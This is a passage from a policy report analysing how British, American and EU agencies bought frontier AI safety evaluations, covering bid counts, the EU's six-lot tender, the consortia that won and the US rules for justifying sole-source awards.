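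|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated chemistry and biology benchmarks | DSIT, July 2024 | Firms on a purchasing list for AI | 4 | Deloitte | £400,000 |
| Laboratory trial of human uplift | DSIT, August 2024 | Firms on a purchasing list for research | 2 | Imperial College Projects | £210,281 |
| Chemistry and biology evaluations | DSIT, February 2025 | Any firm | 3 | Deloitte | £950,000 |
| Cyber and autonomy research and evaluations | DSIT, July 2025 | Firms on the AI list | 18 | Rethink Priorities UK | £5 million |
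| Chemistry and biology evaluations | NIST, August 2025 | Any firm | Not in the award notice | Five firms | Up to $3 million |
| Cyber evaluation tasks | NIST, September 2025 | Three firms | 2 | Analygence | Up to $2.1 million |

### Eighteen bids for cyber and autonomy work

On July 1, 2025, DSIT signed a contract for research and evaluations of frontier models' capabilities in cyber attack and autonomy. It had received 18 bids, 13 from small and medium-sized firms, according to its *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). The winner, Rethink Priorities UK, is a small organization with an address in Eastbourne. The Rethink Priorities name is better known for research on animal welfare and charitable giving than for testing AI models.

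The 18 bids suggest that METR, Irregular and a few others are not the only ones who can do this work. The bidders thought they had a chance, and most were small enough that the cost of writing a bid would have mattered to them. Less than 17 months earlier, DSIT had stated that only Pattern Labs could supply its cyber evaluation. The bids don't prove that statement false, since the field grew in the meantime and the jobs may have differed.

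Bidders also had to compete for the whole contract, because DSIT did not divide it into lots. Dividing it might have drawn even more bids and would have let DSIT keep two or three suppliers active instead of one.

DSIT bought the work through the government's dynamic purchasing system for AI. Under the 2015 Regulations, a buyer using such a system must invite every supplier admitted to the relevant category to bid, but doesn't have to advertise the contract publicly. An evaluator that hadn't joined the system, which could easily be true of a nonprofit in California, may not have known about the contract.

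The contract's value doubled from DSIT's initial estimate of £2.5 million to a final £5 million, and DSIT did not explain the difference in the notice. The bids may have come in high, or DSIT may have decided to buy more. An expensive bid could still win, because quality counted for 70 percent of the score, price for 20 and social value (wider benefits such as jobs and training) for 10. Under a common formula, the cheapest bidder gets all 20 points for price and a bidder charging twice as much gets 10, which it can make up with ten more points for quality. If DSIT told suppliers to expect a £2.5 million contract, some larger firms may have decided it was too small to bid for, and a £5 million contract might have drawn more than 18 bids.

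This competition is easy to miss because DSIT filed it under the same heading as the direct awards of 2024, adding only that it was a "call-off" from the AI list. Anyone sorting the notices by procedure would group it with contracts that no rival could bid for. A count of one bid also does not show whether a contract was open to competition, since DSIT recorded one tender for FutureHouse's direct award although it had not asked anyone else.

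### Fewer bids in British chemistry and biology

DSIT received four bids for its automated chemistry and biology benchmarks and signed a £400,000 contract with Deloitte on July 2, 2024. About six months earlier, it had made a direct award for automated biology benchmarks.

Officials choose which contracts to open to competition, and they are more likely to invite bids when they expect several, so those contracts can make a market seem to have more suppliers than it does. The comparison is useful because DSIT bought similar work with and without competition, and four suppliers responded when it invited bids.

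DSIT next advertised a larger contract. Its open call, *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), published on August 13, offered an estimated £950,000 for 12 months of work, with a possible six-month extension. Three firms bid, one fewer than for the smaller, unadvertised contract, and Deloitte won again.

Several things may have kept the number of bids down. Firms had one month to bid, close to the legal minimum of 30 days for electronic bids, and most of it fell in August. Deloitte was six weeks into its first contract when the call came out, and a rival might have assumed that it would win the second. The job was also broad. According to DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), the supplier would write questions and tasks in both chemistry and biology, draw up marking schemes, provide experts to set human baselines and grade answers, and support the institute's studies of human uplift. A small group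 of virologists could have done parts of this very well but been unable to bid for all of it.

Deloitte expected to pass about 9 percent of the contract, or some £85,500, to subcontractors for laboratory studies, and the institute promised "detailed guidance" for each piece of work. A large consultancy can recruit scientists, rent laboratory time and manage the project, while the institute supplies much of the knowledge about how to test a model. This arrangement opens the work to firms that would not qualify as evaluators on their own, and it favors those that are good at managing contracts.

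The competition was slow. DSIT signed the contract on February 10, 2025, 181 days after the call. Bidding took one month, and choosing the winner and completing the paperwork took the other five. DSIT had asked bidders to keep their offers open for three months and signed almost two months after that period ended. A consultancy can hold a team in reserve for that long more easily than a nonprofit with a dozen staff. The delay is a fair argument for direct awards when a model is about to be released, although much of it came after the bids were in and was not spent waiting for suppliers.

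The British contract that drew the fewest bids, two, was for a laboratory trial. DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024) describes a randomized controlled trial in which people with varying expertise in biology would attempt a laboratory task with help from internet search, a state-of-the-art language model or a human expert. The aim was to measure how far a model makes synthetic biology accessible to non-experts. Imperial College Projects, a company owned by Imperial College London, won the contract for £210,281.

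It isn't surprising that few organizations offered to do this, since the supplier needed a teaching laboratory or something like it, volunteers, safety approvals and people who knew how to run a trial. But many universities have all of those, and DSIT's choice of purchasing list may partly explain why more of them did not bid. The list, called Research and Insights, is also used for surveys and market research, so a biology department would have little reason to be on it.

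DSIT had at least two bidders in each of these three competitions. The counts of two, three and four suggest a thinner market than the one for cyber and autonomy. That is plausible, because wet-lab studies require a laboratory, whereas a programmer can learn to write agent tasks on an ordinary computer. But these contracts were also much smaller, and nobody knows how many firms would have bid for £5 million of biology work.

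### NIST's five agreements

NIST opened its chemistry and biology work to all bidders and picked several winners. In its notice, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), NIST promised full and open competition and said the requirement was new and had no incumbent. It published the notice on April 2, 2025, and amended it four times. Three amendments answered suppliers' questions. The last changed the statement of work and the instructions to bidders, and moved the deadline to June 17.

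NIST warned bidders that it had not yet obtained the approvals it needed under Executive Order 14222, the order behind the Department of Government Efficiency's cost cutting. If the approvals did not come, NIST could cancel the solicitation, and it would not pay anyone's bidding costs. A small evaluator might reasonably have decided to spend those weeks working for a developer instead of preparing a bid.

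On August 14, NIST (2025) made agreements with five organizations:

- Battelle Memorial Institute, a large nonprofit research contractor in Ohio
- Deloitte Consulting
- Frontier Design Group, a company in Alexandria, Virginia
- SecureBio
- Signature Science

NIST did not give the number of bids in its award notice. The number of winners is better evidence of how many suppliers could do the work, because NIST judged all five winning bids good enough. An American official who claimed in 2026 that only one source could write chemical and biological tests would have to explain what had happened to the other four winners, or why the new job was so different.

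The awards did not commit NIST to buy anything from the five firms. They are basic ordering agreements, which set the terms for future purchases but are not themselves contracts. The $3 million ceiling appears to be a total for all five, over one year and up to four optional years. Signature Science (2025) also announced that NIST would issue task orders "under a $3M ceiling". Split evenly among the firms over five years, that is $120,000 per firm per year, which would hardly pay for one experienced scientist. SecureBio and Signature Science have other customers to keep their teams together, but an evaluator without other customers could not build a business on these agreements.

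Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, a page in a commercial database of federal contracts, lists one order to SecureBio, dated October 17, 2025, for about $331,800, which is about 11 percent of the ceiling. Sweetspot's *SecureBio Inc*, a contractor profile, showed that order as the company's only federal award as of May 2026.

It is unclear whether NIST asked the other four to compete for that order. Federal Compass does not list the number of offers, and NIST has not announced how it chose SecureBio. Under the FAR, officers have long had to obtain competition before placing an order under a basic ordering agreement, and they may not use such an agreement to restrict competition. But below the ordinary limit for simplified purchases, an officer who decides that only one source is reasonably available can approach it alone and explain why in the file. That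 limit rose to $350,000 on October 1, 2025, two weeks before the order. NIST could lawfully have sent the requirement to all five firms or, with a good enough reason, only to SecureBio.

The open competition of 2025 had a lasting effect if NIST asks all five suppliers for a price on each order. If it instead decides in advance who gets each order, each supplier faces no competition for its part of the work. That could still be sensible for some orders. SecureBio helped write the Virology Capabilities Test, so it would have had an advantage if NIST wanted more questions in the same style. Battelle or Signature Science would be at least as natural a choice for questions on nerve agents.

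The first year of the agreements ended on August 17, 2026. There is no known announcement of an extension or of orders to the other four.

### Two bids from a field of three

For cyber tests, NIST used a contract vehicle, an umbrella contract whose holders compete among themselves for later orders. HigherGov (2025), another commercial database, lists a one-year order worth up to $2,095,338 to develop "evaluation tasks for assessing cybersecurity capabilities of frontier models". NIST received two bids and chose Analygence, a cybersecurity contractor. About three months into the order, NIST had committed $813,700.

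NIST could have received at most three bids, so the two it got are weak evidence of a thin market. Only holders of the Cybersecurity and Privacy Support Services (CAPSS) contract vehicle could bid, and there are three: Analygence, CyberESI and Electrosoft. NIST (2023) reserved the vehicle entirely for small businesses. OrangeSlices AI, a news site about federal contracting, reports that 14 firms competed for a place on it, so 11 small companies that wanted this kind of work could not bid.

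NIST also chose the three holders with other work in mind. *3 companies awarded spots on 125m NIST cybersecurity and privacy support services* (Cooper, 2023) lists the five sample jobs on which NIST had asked for the industry's views, which were support for standards, software development, cybersecurity education, the validation of cryptography, and supply chains. A firm could do well on all of those without having tested a language model, and one of the 11 losing bidders might have been better at testing models than any of the winners.

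Orders with no obvious connection to frontier models have drawn about as many bids as the cyber evaluation order. HigherGov (2026) records two bids for an order that began in February 2026, two for a March order worth up to $5.7 million, and three for one that Analygence began in June. In 2024 Analygence beat two rivals for a job in cybersecurity analysis and email support (OrangeSlices AI, *ANALYGENCE wins NIST Cybersecurity and Privacy Support Services (CAPSS) IDIQ support task*). Many companies can support an email system, so the two bids for the cyber evaluation order are good evidence about CAPSS but very weak evidence of how many organizations can write hacking tasks for AI models.

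The labels attached to these orders can also mislead. NIST (2024) wrote of the 2024 job that "Fair opportunity was given", which means only that holders of the vehicle had a fair chance to compete. HigherGov lists the cyber evaluation order under a category that begins "Full and open competition" and continues "after exclusion of sources". The excluded sources were all organizations other than small businesses, and the vehicle then excluded nearly all the small businesses too.

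The small-business rule excludes many of the specialists regardless of their skill. Federal rules count only for-profit companies as small businesses, so METR, SecureBio and RAND could not have bid for the cyber order even if they had held a place on the contract vehicle. If NIST had reserved its chemistry and biology work for small businesses, it would have lost most of the five organizations it chose. Battelle and SecureBio are nonprofits, and Deloitte is far too large. Signature Science would normally be ruled out by the size of its parent, the Southwest Research Institute. Only Frontier Design Group might have qualified.

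Analygence could have hired an excluded specialist as a subcontractor, but HigherGov lists no subcontracts under this order. On a reserved service contract, the main contractor can generally pass no more than half the money to firms that are not small businesses. An agency also doesn't normally have to advertise an order under an existing contract vehicle in advance, so a specialist looking for a partner might have learned about the job only after it was awarded.

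NIST had earlier invited any company to say whether it could help test models' cyber capabilities, in a sources-sought notice reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *NIST Sources Sought*. Firms could offer just one part of the work, such as automated benchmarks or tasks with data on how long human experts take. NIST published a similar notice on models' software engineering and AI research capabilities. It has not published the replies to the cyber notice, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose CAPSS because the three holders looked strong or because placing an order there was easier.

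Convenience is a reasonable argument, up to a point, for using an existing contract vehicle. Its holders have already agreed terms with NIST, and contracts with small businesses help an agency meet federal targets. The open route that NIST took for biology was slower, taking 134 days from the first notice to the agreements and another 64 days to the order for SecureBio. Someone who has to test a new model soon will be tempted to use the existing vehicle.

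The British purchasing list and CAPSS both let the buyer avoid a full public tender, but they have very different effects on who can compete. A cyber evaluator founded in 2024 could join the British list and bid the following year, but it could not join CAPSS, which NIST had already awarded in December 2023 for up to five years.

NIST again has to choose whether to reserve a competition for small businesses. In February 2026 it asked for companies that could host and run open-weight models for its evaluations, and the replies would help it decide, according to MeriTalk's *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews*. The Analygence order was due to end on August 31, 2026, and no successor has appeared in public.

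### What a bid count leaves out

Neither government publishes how many of its bids were of good quality. DSIT's 18 could have included a dozen from experienced evaluators, or three from evaluators and 15 from software consultancies. DSIT scored the bids for quality, and those scores would largely show how many were good, even without the bidders' names. A researcher could request the scores under the Freedom of Information Act, though DSIT might refuse on the ground that they are commercially sensitive.

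Most of these competitions were also for parts of an evaluation. Deloitte was to write questions, marking schemes and baselines for the institute in London, and Analygence was to write tasks for NIST. A contractor can do this work without access to an unreleased model, because both governments have their own staff to run the tests. The cyber and autonomy contract may have gone further, but DSIT's description of it, "high quality research and evaluations", could mean anything from a literature survey to a complete test. The bids are therefore decent evidence that several organizations can build parts of an evaluation, but weak evidence of how many could take a model from a developer, draw out its full ability and report back in time for the release.

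The 18 bids in London may be the figure that matters for a government with its own testing team. If that team has access to the models, it can keep the final test in-house and invite bids for nearly everything that goes into it. A government without such a team has to buy the whole service, so it can't draw much reassurance from the London figure.

A single bid may represent several organizations. Evaluators formed consortia for the European Commission's AI safety tender, for example, and three bids of that kind might contain eight or nine capable groups. Two rival bidders also sometimes use the same specialist subcontractor, so the same five virologists appear in both proposals.

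A count of bids doesn't show who didn't bid. Neither DSIT nor NIST named the losing bidders, so outsiders can't tell whether METR or Apollo Research sought the British contract. A capable evaluator may have been too busy, unwilling to spend a month on forms, or unaware of the invitation because it wasn't on the right list. Any of these would produce the same low count as a shortage of skill, but a buyer can address most of them within a few months.

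At least one company outside NIST's group of five has since done the kind of work the five were hired to do. On October 28, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported on DualChem, a Scale AI benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. (CAISSI is the center's new abbreviation.) Scale made DualChem through a partnership with the center, so the project isn't included in any count of bids. Whether Scale tried for one of the 2025 agreements is not public.

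## The European Commission's six-lot tender for AI safety testing

Each of the 18 bidders for DSIT's July 2025 cyber and autonomy contract had to bid for the whole job. On July 10, nine days after DSIT signed the contract, the European Commission opened a tender for similar work, divided into six lots that organizations could bid for and win separately.

The buyer was the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. In its notice for tender EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032, titled *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, it asked for outside help with three powers under the Act. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor developers' compliance, Article 92 lets it evaluate their models, and Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability.

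Article 92 also makes contractors less dependent on developers' goodwill. The Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. British and American evaluators mostly rely on voluntary agreements. A contractor for the AI Office could therefore qualify without a relationship with any developer. The power is less useful before a model is released, and under the Act's original schedule it applied only from August 2, 2026.

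### The six lots

The tender's planned budget was €9.08 million, which SamuelK (2025) breaks down by lot in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*. Two of the lead contractors, FAR.AI and Technopolis Group, have announced their wins in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) and *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026), respectively.

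| Lot | Subject | Planned budget | Contractors known so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | Not confirmed |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not confirmed |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead not confirmed |
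| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group (lead), TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult and Spark |
| 6 | Agentic evaluation interface | €1.08 million | Not confirmed |

Loss of control means AI systems becoming too autonomous, deceptive or hard to control. Sociotechnical risks are wider social harms, such as discrimination. The total may have risen before bidding opened, since licitatia.ro's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* (2025), a listing on a Romanian tender website, gives an estimated value of €9.33 million. The reason for the extra €250,000 is unclear.

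Contractors on the five risk lots have similar duties, though the scope varies by lot:

- hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds
- build new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission
- fit existing public evaluations into the same framework
- write a standard procedure and reporting template for assessing risk
- carry out complex evaluations on demand, such as red teaming and studies of human uplift
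- brief the office regularly on new models, incidents and testing methods

This work is broader than the contracts Deloitte won in London because these contractors also help decide how much risk is acceptable. A threshold from a workshop could later influence whether the AI Office investigates a model, so the choice of contractor matters even if the office runs every test itself.

The contractor for Lot 6 supplies software, cloud support and a method for testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser. Buying these separately can bring more bidders into the other lots because, for example, a group that knows how people manipulate one another does not need to build a platform for running agents if the Commission already has one. But if Lot 6 is late or poorly done, it could delay work on several risks at once.

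The budgets are modest for the amount of work. Lot 1's planned budget comes to €600,000 a year over three years. DSIT's £5 million contract for cyber and autonomy was worth considerably more than the planned budgets for Lots 2 and 3 combined. Some capable organizations may have decided that the money did not justify a three-year obligation to a regulator, so a low number of bids would partly reflect the budget.

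Neither FAR.AI nor Technopolis gives the final value of its contract or the number of rival bids. EU award notices normally contain both figures for each lot, and without them it isn't possible to identify a lot that drew only one bid. Lots 1 and 5 clearly led to contracts, and Lot 4 evidently did too, because FAR.AI reports that it will do red teaming there as a subcontractor. The outcomes of Lots 2, 3 and 6 are unconfirmed, and two of them cover cyber and autonomy, the fields that drew many bidders in Britain.

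A lot that drew only one bid would still count as competed under EU rules, and the Commission could award it. As with a sole-source award, the Commission would have no other bidder to choose. But the bidder would have set its price without knowing it was the only one, and other organizations could have bid.

### Who could bid, and on what terms

*EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (Werner, 2025) reported that the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. Under the fund's work program (Digital Europe Programme, 2026), funding is available to EU member states and associated countries, such as Norway, unless a tender's specifications provide otherwise. If the Commission had applied that rule strictly, it would have excluded most of the best-known evaluators, which are American or British.

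FAR.AI, based in Berkeley, California, and SecureBio, based in Massachusetts, are full members of the consortium that won Lot 1, so the tender evidently did not exclude all foreign organizations. The Financial Regulation also opens the Commission's tenders to bidders from countries in the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, where that agreement covers the contract. FAR.AI and SecureBio may have qualified this way, although a foreign organization can also bid through a European branch.

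Organizations excluded by the access rules may still have been able to take part as subcontractors. SamuelK answered a reader's question about eligibility with a ChatGPT summary of the tender, according to which the rules did not apply to subcontractors. An AI-generated summary is weak evidence on a legal point, but it is consistent with the membership of Lot 1, which includes GovAI, a British research organization, as a subcontractor.

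The Commission's selection criteria cover a bidder's legal standing, finances and professional ability to do the work. SamuelK, whose company helps organizations bid for EU contracts, roughly estimated that an organization with fewer than 15 people would need a partner, that one with 15 to 50 might manage alone, and that every bidder would need at least one significant earlier project to cite. He had a commercial interest in persuading people that bidding takes help. The last requirement would be the hardest for a newcomer, who would have no such project to cite.

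Bidders can get around that problem by relying on another organization's capacities, which the Financial Regulation allows if they can prove that those capacities will be available. When the same part of the European Commission later sought bids for two public chatbots, its *Tender Specifications* included commitment letter forms for subcontractors and for any other organization on which the bidder relies.

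The chatbot tender also has a form on which bidders declare that they have no conflict of interest and no "professional conflicting interest". The safety tender probably had a similar form, since both fall under the same regulation. The Commission may find that a bidder lacks the professional capacity for a contract if the bidder's other interests could harm its work on that contract. It can also reject a bidder that helped prepare the tender documents, if that involvement distorts competition and no milder remedy would work.

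These rules matter a good deal to evaluators because many earn money from the developers whose models they would assess for the AI Office. The AI Act is stricter about experts whom the Commission appoints to carry out a formal evaluation under Article 92, who must be independent of every AI provider. Writing tests for the AI Office does not by itself make a contractor one of those experts. A group with a developer among its customers might therefore be allowed to build a test but not to run it in an enforcement case, which would leave fewer candidates for the most sensitive work.

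### How a consortium won Lot 1

Lot 1 was still too broad for most specialists. The contractor had to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, model the risks, build the tests and attack the models. The winning bid combined six organizations:

| Organization | Role in the bid | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Lead | AI safety research and red teaming |
| SecureBio | Partner | Assessment of biological threats |
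| SaferAI | Partner | AI governance and risk modeling |
| GovAI | Subcontractor | Threat modeling |
| Nemesys Insights | Subcontractor | Expertise in CBRN threats |
| Equistamp | Subcontractor | Evaluation engineering |

FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022, contributes knowledge of AI models rather than of weapons. SecureBio contributes expertise in biological threats. SecureBio (2026) says it will adapt established tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones for threats that those miss, establish human baselines and build software for running biology evaluations. All four tasks concern biology, so SecureBio would have needed partners to lead a bid for the whole lot, but by joining this bid it could work on the part that matched its expertise.

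Subcontracting also helps small organizations by limiting their liability. Partners in a joint bid normally answer to the Commission together, so each can become liable if another fails to deliver, while a subcontractor answers only to the contractor that hired it. A company with a handful of engineers can therefore work on a three-year government contract without being responsible for whether other companies provide the nuclear expertise.

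Deloitte's chemistry and biology contract in London fills the gaps differently, with a large consultancy in charge and little subcontracting. In Lot 1, specialists hold the contract themselves and can cite it in their next bid. They also have more coordinating to do on a small budget. Split evenly, the planned amount would give each of the six €100,000 a year.

SamuelK had complained that EU contracts for AI work kept going to "the same standard consultants", who knew the paperwork well and the subject badly. The known results support him only in part. Technopolis is an established policy consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of voluntary commitments for developers, which probably strengthened its bid for Lot 5. But its partners include TNO, a Dutch applied research organization, and Algorithm Audit, which studies bias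 in algorithms, along with academics from Leiden and Oxford. The bid seems to have combined Technopolis's knowledge of the paperwork, which such specialists tend to lack, with much of the subject knowledge that SamuelK said consultancies lacked.

The Commission's early publicity gave possible bidders more time to find partners. In the spring of 2025, before bidding opened, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described all six lots and told readers how to sign up for news of the tender. Some possible bidders still came to it late. AI Safety Berlin's *Online Q&A* about EU tenders had 41 people registered, and its organizers remarked that many AI safety organizations did not seem to be applying. The event took place on August 18 and bids were due on August 25, which left very little time to find a partner, agree on who does what and complete a bid.

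### Partners who might have been rivals

Joint bidding lets specialists into the market, but it can also reduce the number of bids. The six organizations offered one plan at one price. If SecureBio and Nemesys Insights had found a different software partner, and FAR.AI and Equistamp had recruited another group of biologists, the Commission would have had two bids to compare, with different ideas about what to test.

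One strong joint bid may have served the Commission at least as well as two weaker bids. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a joint bid does not normally restrict competition if none of the partners could have carried out the contract alone. The guidelines are stricter where a tender is divided into lots and each partner could have bid for one by itself. The Lot 1 consortium is easy to defend under these rules because few evaluators could cover anthrax, nerve agents and nuclear material without help.

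The Commission chose to make the lot this broad, however. If biology had been a separate lot, SecureBio might have led a bid and faced a rival such as Deloitte or Signature Science. But the Commission would have had more, smaller contracts to manage, and a lot for radiological and nuclear risks might have been too small for anyone to think it worth bidding.

Some of the same organizations also win work from more than one government. SecureBio holds one of NIST's five agreements for chemistry and biology, and it calls the Commission's contract its "second major government contract" for such tests. SaferAI won its British direct award in October 2025, while the Commission was still deciding on the bids. Each award makes an organization look like a safer choice to the next buyer, who is likely to ask about earlier projects.

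If Washington and Brussels both use the Virology Capabilities Test, they can compare their results and avoid paying twice for the same questions. But they would also share the test's mistakes. If it had a gap in its coverage of plant diseases, for example, neither government would have a second method for noticing it.

Evaluators' limited capacity is a more immediate problem. Governments want evaluations at the same time, when a developer finishes an important model, so two governments that both use SecureBio as a supplier may have to wait for the same virologists.

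### What a direct award would have required

The Commission could have avoided a tender only by using an exception in the Financial Regulation, which governs its purchases in place of the directive. Point 11.1(b) of the regulation's Annex I allows a direct award, formally a "negotiated procedure without prior publication of a contract notice", when only one supplier can meet the need. Point 11.3 adds the familiar conditions that there is no reasonable alternative and that the requirements were not artificially narrowed. The Commission must also record the circumstances that justify the procedure.

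The Commission would have struggled to meet those conditions for Lot 1. NIST made its agreements with five suppliers of such tests 11 days before the European bids were due, so the Commission could hardly have claimed that there was only one supplier. A direct award to SecureBio to use its virology test would have been easier to justify, provided that no other test would do and nobody else could obtain a license, but it would have covered only one item in one lot. The case for a direct award would have been weaker still for Lot 6, because the UK AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and any competent company can build on it.

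Urgency would not have justified a direct award either, because the AI Act had set its enforcement dates a year before the tender. A rival could have asked the EU's General Court to annul such an award, normally within two months of learning of it.

The regulation gives a buyer more freedom once it has tried competition. If an open tender draws no suitable bid, point 11.1(a) lets the Commission negotiate directly with a supplier, as long as it does not substantially change the original terms. If one of the six lots failed this way, the Commission could lawfully have approached a single evaluator, and the failed lot would have been much better evidence than an official's opinion that there were few suitable suppliers.

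Point 11.1(e) allows repeat purchases from a supplier that won its first contract in a competition. The buyer must have announced this possibility in the original tender and has three years to use it. A contract record on Stotles shows that the European Food Safety Authority, an EU agency, relied on this point to enlarge existing suppliers' contracts without a new notice. If the 2025 AI safety tender contained that announcement, the AI Office could buy more of the same work from the Lot 1 consortium without inviting other bidders.

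The open tender took about half a year. Bidders had 46 days, somewhat more than the regulation's usual minimum of 37 for open tenders. The Commission then took more than four months to choose the winners and complete the contracts. Technopolis Group first met with the office in January 2026. DSIT's open chemistry and biology tender took about as long, although it had only one contract to award.

A direct award would have avoided the bidding period and the comparison of rival bids, but it would not have saved all six months. The Commission would still have had to describe the work, examine an offer, check the supplier and agree on a contract. The wait did little harm in this case because the contractors started about seven months before the AI Office's powers to evaluate models took effect, and no test of a particular model was pending.

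The delay would be much harder to accept for a model due out next month, but the AI Office should not need a new tender to test one. Its contractors have agreed to carry out complex evaluations on demand, so until their contracts expire around the end of 2028, it can order an urgent test from a supplier that has already won a competition.

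## A US only-one-source justification, worked through for autonomy testing

NIST invited bids and chose suppliers for biology and cyber, but it has announced no supplier for autonomy. It began looking for one on March 5, 2025, when it published a sources-sought notice for help building evaluations of how well frontier models do software engineering and AI research (NIST, 2025).

The work covered most of autonomy testing. A contractor might test whether a model can write and repair software, form and check hypotheses about AI model design, or manage a large training run. NIST also wanted to know whether a model could interfere with AI development through sabotage, deception or self-exfiltration (copying itself out of its developer's control).

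Firms could offer just one part of the work, as with NIST's cyber notice, so a group with 50 good tasks but no computing platform could reply.

Other conditions were stricter. Firms had ten days to respond, ending on a Saturday. NIST asked for the identifier from an active registration in the government's contractor database and warned that registering can take several weeks, so a firm that wasn't already registered was probably too late. Firms also needed experience assessing frontier models, and assessing AI systems for procurement did not count.

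These conditions could make it look as if there were fewer sources than the law recognizes. A software company that could have hired two experienced evaluators might have counted as a responsible source under the Competition in Contracting Act, but might have read the notice and decided not to reply. So even if NIST received only one reply, that would have been poor evidence that only one source existed.

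NIST wrote that it might later hold a competition and award a contract. No solicitation or award for this work has come to light. NIST bought its biology and cyber work within six months of the notice, so a general halt in buying doesn't explain the gap. It may have built the autonomy tests itself, obtained them through a research agreement, or dropped the project. Nothing suggests that NIST made a sole-source award, but an agency might want to make one for the kind of work the notice describes.

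### From the need to a published justification

The only-one-source test is now at FAR 6.103-1, part of the rewritten text that agencies began using in 2025, according to the White House budget office (OMB, 2026).

Observers disagree about how much the rewrite changes. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) predicts that sole-source awards will be easier to justify and possibly more common. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) describes the proposed Part 6 as a simplification that leaves competition policy and procedures substantively unchanged. Hogan Lovells has the better argument on the law, because the FAR Council cannot loosen a test that Congress wrote. But George Mason University could be right about practice, because contracting officers now have fewer examples to follow and can approve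 larger awards alone.

An agency first describes its need, and the wording can determine the outcome. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text, a requirement for a particular brand, or for features peculiar to one manufacturer, prevents full and open competition and needs its own justification. Adding "or equal" to a brand name avoids this. If a buyer treated a task suite the same way, it could ask for "METR's HCAST suite or equal" and state what would count as equal, such as unpublished tasks of similar length with human completion times.

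The text also describes two situations in which an agency may treat a service as having only one source:

- **An unsolicited research proposal.** An evaluator may bring the agency a unique and innovative idea that the government cannot otherwise get. The idea must not resemble a competition already pending, so an evaluator could not have read a NIST solicitation and sent the same project back as its own.
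- **A follow-on contract.** A new supplier might duplicate substantial costs that competition would not recover, or cause unacceptable delays. For civilian agencies this covers only major systems and highly specialized equipment. The Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard may also use it for highly specialized services.

Testing a model is a service, so NIST would have trouble using the follow-on rule. It also couldn't ask the Pentagon to buy the test for it just to use the Pentagon's broader powers, because the same part of the FAR bars an agency from buying through another agency to avoid the competition rules.

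The agency next does market research to find out who could do the work. If it still believes that only one source can, it normally publishes a notice of intent. NIST's 2022 *Notice of Intent to Sole Source* follows the usual form. NIST named the supplier it wanted for an AI advisory committee's support work, listed the tasks, gave its reasons and told other firms when to send capability statements. An agency normally waits at least 15 days after such a notice before requesting a proposal, though it can wait less for commercial services. It must consider every capability statement it receives.

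The contracting officer then writes the justification. Among other things, it must contain:

- a description of the work and its estimated value
- the legal ground, and a demonstration that the contractor's unique qualifications or the nature of the purchase requires its use
- the market research and its results, or the reason for doing none
- the efforts made to obtain offers from as many sources as possible
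- the names of any sources that expressed interest in writing
- a finding that the cost will be fair and reasonable
- any steps the agency may take to remove barriers to competition before it buys again

The technical staff must certify that the data they supply is accurate and complete. This matters for AI evaluation because a contracting officer is unlikely to know whether one task suite could replace another and will rely on technical staff who may already have a favorite.

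The contract's value, including all options, determines who approves the justification. In 2025, the limit for a contracting officer acting alone rose from $750,000 to $900,000 (Federal Register, 2025). Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) lists the Defense Department's limits, which are now much higher.

| Approving official | Civilian agencies, such as NIST | Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting officer | Up to $900,000 | Up to $10 million |
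| Advocate for competition | Up to $20 million | Up to $100 million |
| Head of the procuring activity | Up to $90 million | Up to $500 million |
| Senior procurement executive | Above $90 million | Above $500 million |

The advocate for competition is the first approver whose job includes challenging barriers to competition, but many evaluation contracts are too small to need the advocate's approval. The same officer could write and approve the justification for an $800,000 contract at NIST or an $8 million contract at the Pentagon.

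The agency must publish the justification within 14 days after the award and keep it online for at least 30 days. Before publishing, it removes the contractor's trade secrets, and it can withhold the whole document if publication would compromise national security or create other security risks. If the test takes four weeks, competitors may not see the reasons until the work is half done, so the earlier notice of intent is more useful to them.

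### Small purchases

For purchases up to $15,000, an officer can generally buy from one supplier at a reasonable price. From there up to the $350,000 limit for simplified purchases, an officer who finds only one source reasonably available must record the reason in the file but does not need a formal justification.

Outsiders don't normally see that file. The threshold for publishing contract notices remains $25,000 because of trade agreements, so an evaluator might learn that an agency was about to give a rival a $200,000 order without learning why. An order of that size could pay for useful autonomy work, such as a set of new tasks or the human baselines for an existing set.

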